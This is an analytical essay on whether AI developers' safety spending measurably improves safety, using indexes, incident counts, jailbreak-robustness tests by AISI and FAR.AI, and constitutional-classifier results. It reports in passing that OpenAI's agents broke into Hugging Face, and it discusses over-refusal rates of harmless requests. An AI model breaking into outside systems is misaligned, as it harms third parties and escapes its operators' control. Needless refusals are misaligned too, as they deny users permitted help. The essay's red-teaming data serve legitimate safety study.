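Part of the link is built into the index, because answering the survey is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, that indicator could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07 points. Answering might therefore explain Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba, but not the gap between Meta, at 1.32, and Alibaba, at 0.87.

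Answers can also earn a company credit on other indicators by revealing practices it had never made public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives an idea of how much this could matter. In 2024, its organisers asked companies to report on themselves for the first time, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Three of the 14 companies earned about half of their points from new information. Wan and colleagues likewise found that companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored considerably higher.

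A company with poor safety practices may gain nothing by disclosing them. Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. FLI found no public mention of such testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. All four got an F in Risk Assessment, so Z.ai did not get a higher grade for its disclosure.

A company's silence is a bad sign only if the company cares about the grade and can answer with little effort. Economists would then expect a company with good practices to reveal them, so readers should assume that silent companies have less to reveal. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral may see little benefit in a good grade from an American non-profit, and companies with few safety staff may have nobody to fill in a long questionnaire. Anthropic has the best grade in FLI's index but didn't submit a report to Wan and colleagues, who gathered the information themselves and found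 that Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, along with other information.

Outsiders can test a company's model whether or not the company answers a survey, so test results can help distinguish a failure to respond from poor safety practice. On the Center for AI Safety's suite, where lower is safer, the four companies that didn't respond average 58.2, while the four that responded and have scores average 47.3. The companies that didn't respond also do worse on average on FLI's other three suites. These results are some evidence that their low grades reflect real weaknesses. But xAI and Alibaba each beat some of the companies that responded on at least one suite, so an F for a company that didn't respond is better evidence about its disclosure than about its model.

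Mistral made a different objection to the index, telling Axios that the approach penalises open-weight models, which customers can fit with whatever safety controls they need. This fairly describes how businesses use its models, but it doesn't explain why Mistral's model came last on all four suites.

### When developers test their rivals

Developers sometimes test other companies' models along with their own. Reuel and colleagues examined 248 sources published after a model's release, and 20 of them contain such comparisons. These comparisons avoid the problem of each developer using different tests, and the testers know the subject well. But a developer has a commercial interest in the result. It may also favour itself unintentionally, because it designs tests around the problems it has already worked on.

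Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoided selective reporting in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but did worse than o3 on jailbreak tests. Anthropic's praise for o3 is more credible than praise for its own models would have been, because it had no reason to exaggerate how well a competitor's model behaved.

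Anthropic later released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out scenarios with another and a third grades the behaviour. In its first comparison of 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for first. Anthropic chose the scenarios and the traits to grade, so a good score for Claude may partly show that Claude behaves as Anthropic wants. Because Petri is open-source, outsiders can rerun the comparison with different scenarios and another company's model as the judge. If the ranking stayed the same after both changes, it would be much stronger evidence than Anthropic's comparison alone.

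### Are incidents a better measure?

Real incidents might seem a better measure of safety than tests, because they involve actual harm and developers can't choose the questions. The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 362 cases in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

The totals depend heavily on the collection method. Human editors review each case in that database, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that searches news in many languages. It averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, about as many each month as the database recorded in a year. In a separate business survey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, though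 those affected tended to report more incidents each.

Cases also become public in different ways for different developers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that had strong reason to investigate. Plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and Google over suicides, claiming that the companies' chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm. When xAI's Grok produced antisemitic messages in July 2025, users spread screenshots within hours.

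Other uses of AI are much harder to observe. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, and he said he didn't know how the system had been used. Staff may know about problems that never reach users, but a company can discourage them from speaking, for example with a non-disparagement agreement like Meta's. The public is therefore more likely to hear about a chatbot's offensive message than about a failure in a classified operation or inside a developer's offices.

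A simple equation separates the reasons for a high count:

N = U·h·d

N is the number of known incidents, U is how much people use the model, h is the rate of harmful incidents per use, and d is the share of incidents that become public. Only h measures how safe the model is in use.

Suppose developer A handles a billion conversations with one harmful incident per ten million, and half of its incidents become public, so the public knows of 50. Developer B handles 100 million conversations with five incidents per ten million, and a tenth become public, so the public knows of five. A looks ten times worse than B, although its model is five times safer per conversation. Dividing the public counts by usage makes the two developers look equal. An analyst would also need to know what share of its incidents each developer detects and discloses to recover the true difference.

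Safety investment can affect the share of incidents that become public (d) as well as the rate of harm (h). A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and a conscientious one will publish more of them. If investment halves the rate of harm but triples the share of incidents that become public, the number of public incidents rises by 50%, and an analyst would conclude that the investment had made the model more dangerous.

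The right measure of usage depends on the kind of harm. Self-harm cases can reasonably be divided by the number of conversations, ideally conversations with vulnerable users. For attacks by AI agents, a better denominator would be the hours agents spend working with internet access, including work inside the company. Developers publish little of this data. Wan and colleagues found that usage and its effects are among the subjects companies disclose least about.

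### What disclosure laws will add

The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed cared more about legally required disclosures, so legislation may achieve what researchers' requests have not. According to HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its main provisions have been in effect since January 2026. Reports that follow one legal definition should be easier to compare than news stories, though analysts will still need usage figures.

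According to FLI's summary of the laws, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by stating that nobody independent had tested the model, but readers could then distinguish a lack of outside testing from a failure to report it. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further, because companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their models unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find suitable testers.

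SB 315 also requires an annual audit, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the outcome. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

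An auditor with that access could discover that a developer had left out bad results it was required to report. But the audit checks whether a developer has met its legal duties on its safety framework, not how safe its models are, and a modest framework is easier to comply with. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present evaluation results, similarly warns that developers may treat complete documentation as proof of good testing when it shows only that they filled in every field.

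*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that disclosure rules should therefore target substantive safety outcomes instead of long lists of metrics. One such rule could require developers to list their safety tests in advance, as medical researchers do when they register a trial, and to publish every result, including those for variants they never release. An analyst could then average all five scores from the earlier example, which would remove the 1.16σ bias. No provision in FLI's summary requires developers to do this.

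## Do changes within one developer give better evidence?

Even with better disclosure, Anthropic and xAI would differ in their staff, their customers and their willingness to frustrate users, and any of these differences could explain a gap in safety scores. An analyst can remove many such differences by comparing one developer's models before and after its safety investment changes.

With developers and dates added, the equation from the first section becomes

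S_dt = a_d + b·ln(I_dt) + c·C_dt + λ_t + u_dt

where d is the developer and t the date. The term a_d covers everything about the developer that stays the same, including its release strategy if that never changes. The term λ_t covers whatever changes for all developers at once, such as better jailbreaks. Subtracting the earlier score from the later one gives

ΔS = b·Δln(I) + c·ΔC + Δλ + Δu

The fixed traits drop out because a_d is the same on both dates, but capability and attackers' skill remain, and both usually rise between releases. A before-and-after comparison attributes all of ΔS to investment, so it is accurate only if the other changes are small or cancel out.

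A difference-in-differences comparison deals with part of this problem by subtracting the change in safety at a second developer whose investment stayed the same. For example, if developer A doubles its safety team between two models while developer B keeps its team the same size, we subtract B's change in safety from A's.

| Developer | Attack success before | Attack success after | Fall in points | Fall as a ratio |
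|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, doubles its team | 40% | 20% | 20 | 2 |
| B, no change | 10% | 4% | 6 | 2.5 |

The before-and-after estimate of the effect of A's new staff is 20 points. But B improved by six points without any new staff, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 14. Dividing by ln 2 gives a b of about 20 points. This assumes that, without the new staff, A would have improved by as much as B did. The assumption fails if A's capability rose faster than B's. It also fails if B copied A's new defences, in which case 14 is too low.

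The answer also depends on the scale. B cut its attack success rate by a factor of 2.5 and A only halved its own, so an analyst who compared ratios would conclude that doubling A's team had made its model less safe than it would otherwise have been. More data on A and B wouldn't settle which scale is right.

Errors in counting safety staff can matter less or more when comparing one developer across years than when comparing different developers. If a web search misses the same half of a company's safety staff every year, the error cancels out. If the errors are new each year, they are much larger than the real changes, because a team changes far less from one year to the next than teams differ between companies. For example, if investment typically changes by about 35% from year to year and each count is typically wrong by a factor of two, the estimated return would be only about 9% of the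 true return.

### Anthropic's filters, on and off

The closest thing to a measured return comes from constitutional classifiers, filters that Anthropic trains on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filters on a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks for chemical weapons questions. This is better than an ordinary before-and-after comparison because the model, the attacks and the date were the same.

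Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant.

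The attack success rate therefore fell by 81.6 points for 23.7% more computing, or 3.4 points for each extra 1%. This was an almost 20-fold reduction, or about 4.3 halvings, each requiring 5.5% more computing. These are averages, and further increases in computing may reduce the rate by less. In a separate test on a sample of attacks from human testers, 14% succeeded against a Claude model with ordinary safety training, 2% once it also had a filter on questions, and 0.5% with a second filter on answers. The second filter lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, compared with 12 for the first, but it still cut the remaining successes by three quarters.

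Calculating b from this result requires knowing how much Anthropic was already investing in preventing misuse, which it doesn't publish. With S as the negative logarithm of the attack success rate, so that higher is safer, the filters raised S by 2.97. That makes b 4.3 if the filters doubled Anthropic's investment, or 31 if they increased it by only a tenth.

The human testing is harder to use as evidence because nobody gave the same people the same task on Claude without filters. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated total of 4,720 hours trying, and none succeeded. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a filtered Claude, and one team found a universal jailbreak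 on the sixth or seventh day. Participants learned immediately whether an answer counted, which made their task easier than a real attacker's.

Anthropic has since greatly reduced the compute its filters need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

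| Version | Model protected | Computing cost, first version = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, expensive one for suspicious cases | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
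| Probe of the model's internal activity first, then a filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the first and last versions were equally hard to break, a split of 13 to 1 or better in the last version's favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards partway through. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the filters provide most of the protection. They also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

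Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table lists 0.073% for the first version, which would make the drop about a third. That rate is for Anthropic's later rebuild of the original system, with its own settings, so the 87% drop may come as much from recalibration as from the new design.

The latest version adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test it and the original on the same set of jailbreaks, but if it stops at least as many attacks, the reduction per unit of computing has risen about 24-fold. Anthropic spent less on computing, so the gain must come from something the calculation leaves out, which is mostly research. A newer classifier model and a more efficient pipeline produced a threefold saving by themselves, and Anthropic might have made some of those improvements without any safety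 research.

The paper lists 29 authors, all at Anthropic. If each had worked on it for a full year at a cost of $1 million, the research would have cost $29 million. Anthropic spent about $2.38 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, and 1% of that is $24 million. On these rough assumptions, counting only the cost of computing would more than double the estimated return over those six months. The research would still have saved far more than it cost, because filters at the original 23.7% would have cost about $560 million if they had covered all of that traffic.

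The calculation omits more than staff. Anthropic paid about $150,000 to the people who attacked the prototype and the demonstration, which is trivial compared with the rest. The time of refused users could be worth more. At a million conversations a day, a 0.38-point rise in the refusal rate means 3,800 extra refusals daily. The calculation also leaves out safety projects that failed. A funder who pays for research in advance gets the average project, and this one was probably better than average, since Anthropic had good reason to publish it.

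### The time experts need to break a model

Outside testers have recorded a similar increase in robustness, though their comparison does less to isolate the cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes for the first system, using a publicly known attack, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. AISI puts the increase at about 40-fold.

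AISI doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same developer. The UK government described the change as "between model generations", which could mean successive models from one company or older and newer models from different companies. If the developers were different, this comparison has the same problems as the other comparisons between companies.

The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, such as a safety training technique at OpenAI, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and more work on finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. This is some evidence of a return on effort, but the size of that return can't be estimated because the developers' spending is unknown.

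Luck could explain part of the increase, since each figure is the time to one success. If the two systems were equally hard to break and success came at random, at a steady rate, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but AISI chose this pair to illustrate progress, and pairs chosen for that purpose tend to show large changes.

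Improvement among attackers would instead make the figure too low. Davies says that his team at AISI has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If the team had doubled its speed over the six months, the second system would have taken 14 hours at the team's earlier speed, and the true increase would be about 84-fold. He says that time is a rough measure for his team's purposes too, and that the team is working on better ones.

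Test results also depend on how much access testers have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. A result of seven hours with that much help is better for the developer than the same result without it.

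### Successive models at OpenAI

OpenAI's system cards allow a comparison in which the developer is known. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. On the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours.

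So the time barely seems to have changed, even though OpenAI had invested heavily in between. OpenAI reports spending the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. OpenAI also added filters that read the model's internal activity. In OpenAI's own test, the best attack from the automated search succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks before the final repairs and on none afterwards.

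The two results are compatible because OpenAI measured whether it had repaired one known attack, while AISI looked for new ones. AISI also had unusually good information about GPT-5.6 Sol, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback from its filters. OpenAI notes that many of its regular testers accumulate knowledge across launches. These testers get better at attacking OpenAI's models in particular, so subtracting the trend at another developer wouldn't remove the effect of their improvement.

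OpenAI's refusal scores for biology show a different problem. They cover the model alone, without the filters around it.

| Model | Severe requests, safe answers | Dual-use requests, safe answers | Harmless requests, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 10% to 3.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from about 15% to 30%. By GPT-5.6 Sol, refusals of harmless requests had fallen to about 1%, but unsafe answers to severe requests had risen to 5.7%. OpenAI seems to have made the model stricter and then relaxed it. An analyst who looked only at unsafe answers would conclude that safety rose and then slipped. Over the whole series, however, both scores improved, which changes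 in strictness alone can't explain.

A developer's willingness to block requests can change with every release, so comparisons within one developer don't control for it the way they control for fixed traits. To adjust for it, analysts need a measure of over-refusal at each date.

OpenAI changed its safety effort more visibly in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, delayed parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra and strengthened its safety training. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the failure rate fell almost fivefold.

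Astra is also a more capable model, and the timing of safety investment is a further problem. Companies tend to invest after a bad result, which is often partly bad luck that wouldn't have recurred anyway. Later scores would therefore tend to improve even without the investment, an effect called regression to the mean, but the improvement looks like a return on it. The test set may also exaggerate the improvement. If OpenAI built it partly from attacks that had worked on earlier models, those models would score badly by construction, and almost any new model would look better.

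### Grok's biology safeguards

FAR.AI's tests of xAI allow a better comparison, because some of Grok's safeguards improved while others did not. Using expert-guided attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

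The other four fields can serve as developer B in a difference-in-differences. Grok's staff, training and rise in capability were the same for all five fields, and the same testers attacked it in each field with the same toolkit. A general improvement in the model should have helped in every field, so the pattern suggests that xAI worked on biology in particular. Grok 4.5's early blocking is also much stronger in biology than in any other field, which is consistent with this explanation.

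Chance probably doesn't explain why all ten successes were against the older model. If both models were equally vulnerable and the attacks were independent, this would happen less than one time in a thousand. But the attacks share components, so the ten successes may reflect only three or four separate weaknesses. The threshold for success can also exaggerate small changes. An attack that worked on 76% of requests in Grok 4.3 and 74% in Grok 4.5 would count as a success only against Grok 4.3, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. The success rates of the ten attacks on both models would show how large the changes were.

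The comparison with other fields would also mislead if xAI had moved people from chemistry or cyber to biology, which is quite possible for a company with perhaps two or three safety staff. The move would have made results in the other fields worse, so subtracting them would overstate what the biology work achieved.

Even if xAI did target biology, the size of its investment is unknown and may have been small. This test can't be used to make the same comparison for Anthropic or OpenAI. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either company's previous or current models, so their scores had no room to improve.

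### Departures and weaker pledges

Organisational changes should also show what happens when a developer's investment in safety falls. The clearest candidate is OpenAI's loss of much of its AGI safety staff in 2024.

OpenAI's models showed no visible drop in jailbreak resistance after the departures. AISI names OpenAI's new safety training among the reasons safeguards improved in 2024 and 2025, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal scores above start with GPT-5.2, long after the departures, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI was also growing quickly and may have hired more people to work on misuse than it lost.

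The people who left had mostly worked on how to control much more capable future systems, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure. Even if their work did affect current models, the loss would take years to appear. Suppose a developer's stock of safety knowledge loses a fifth of its value each year, and the developer suddenly halves its annual investment. After one year the stock is still 90% of what it was. If the safety score rises with the logarithm of the stock, it has fallen by only 15% of its eventual drop after one year and 40% after three. By then the developer would have released several new models, each with a change in capability large enough to hide the decline.

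Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic over the same period would make the estimate worse. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic and is an author of both papers on constitutional classifiers. The departures may have made Anthropic's models safer while they weakened OpenAI. A difference-in-differences estimate would count that transfer twice, as a loss at OpenAI and as a gain at Anthropic, even though Anthropic is meant to show what would have happened without the departures.

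The effects of weakening a promise to pause are even harder to test. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Five months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's models.

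That result is weak evidence about the pledge, which would have mattered only in rare cases. If a strict pledge would stop one release in ten, the other nine models would get the same scores with or without it. The tenth would appear on a leaderboard only if the developer had abandoned the pledge, so it would have no score under the strict policy for comparison. Developers' conduct also doesn't closely match their written policies. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 even though its framework gave it more freedom to continue.

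### What thirty years of airline records allow

Economists have studied a similar question in aviation with far better data. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller airlines in the sample.

With records that long, a researcher can compare an airline's bad financial years with its good ones, and use other airlines in the same years to account for general progress in aviation. The researcher can also check whether poor profits came before or after accidents, which matters because a crash can itself cause losses. Thirty-five airlines over 30 years provide up to 1,050 yearly observations. If those were independent, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09. Eight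 AI developers over three years provide only 24 observations, and a correlation would have to be about 0.55 to have the same chance of being detected. Years from the same company are not fully independent, so the smallest detectable correlations are larger than these figures in both cases.

Compulsory reporting matters as much as the number of companies. American airlines had to file their accounts and traffic figures with regulators in a standard form, and federal investigators examined crashes whether or not the airline agreed. Researchers therefore knew how many flights each airline had made, and a serious accident was very unlikely to stay secret. Outsiders don't know how much each AI developer's models are used or what share of incidents become public.

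Aviation also had a consistent measure of safety. Crashes in 1960 and 1985 are recognisably the same kind of event, whereas a jailbreak test from 2024 may be too easy for a model released in 2026. To build a comparable record, testers would have to keep running old attacks on new models and new attacks on old ones. They can test old models only while developers keep them available.

Even Rose's data don't give the return on safety investment, because she compared accidents with profit rather than with spending on safety. A profitable airline may maintain its aircraft better, but it may also have newer planes, more experienced pilots or easier routes. Her result shows that financial pressure and accidents are correlated within a heavily regulated industry, but not how many accidents another dollar of maintenance would have prevented.
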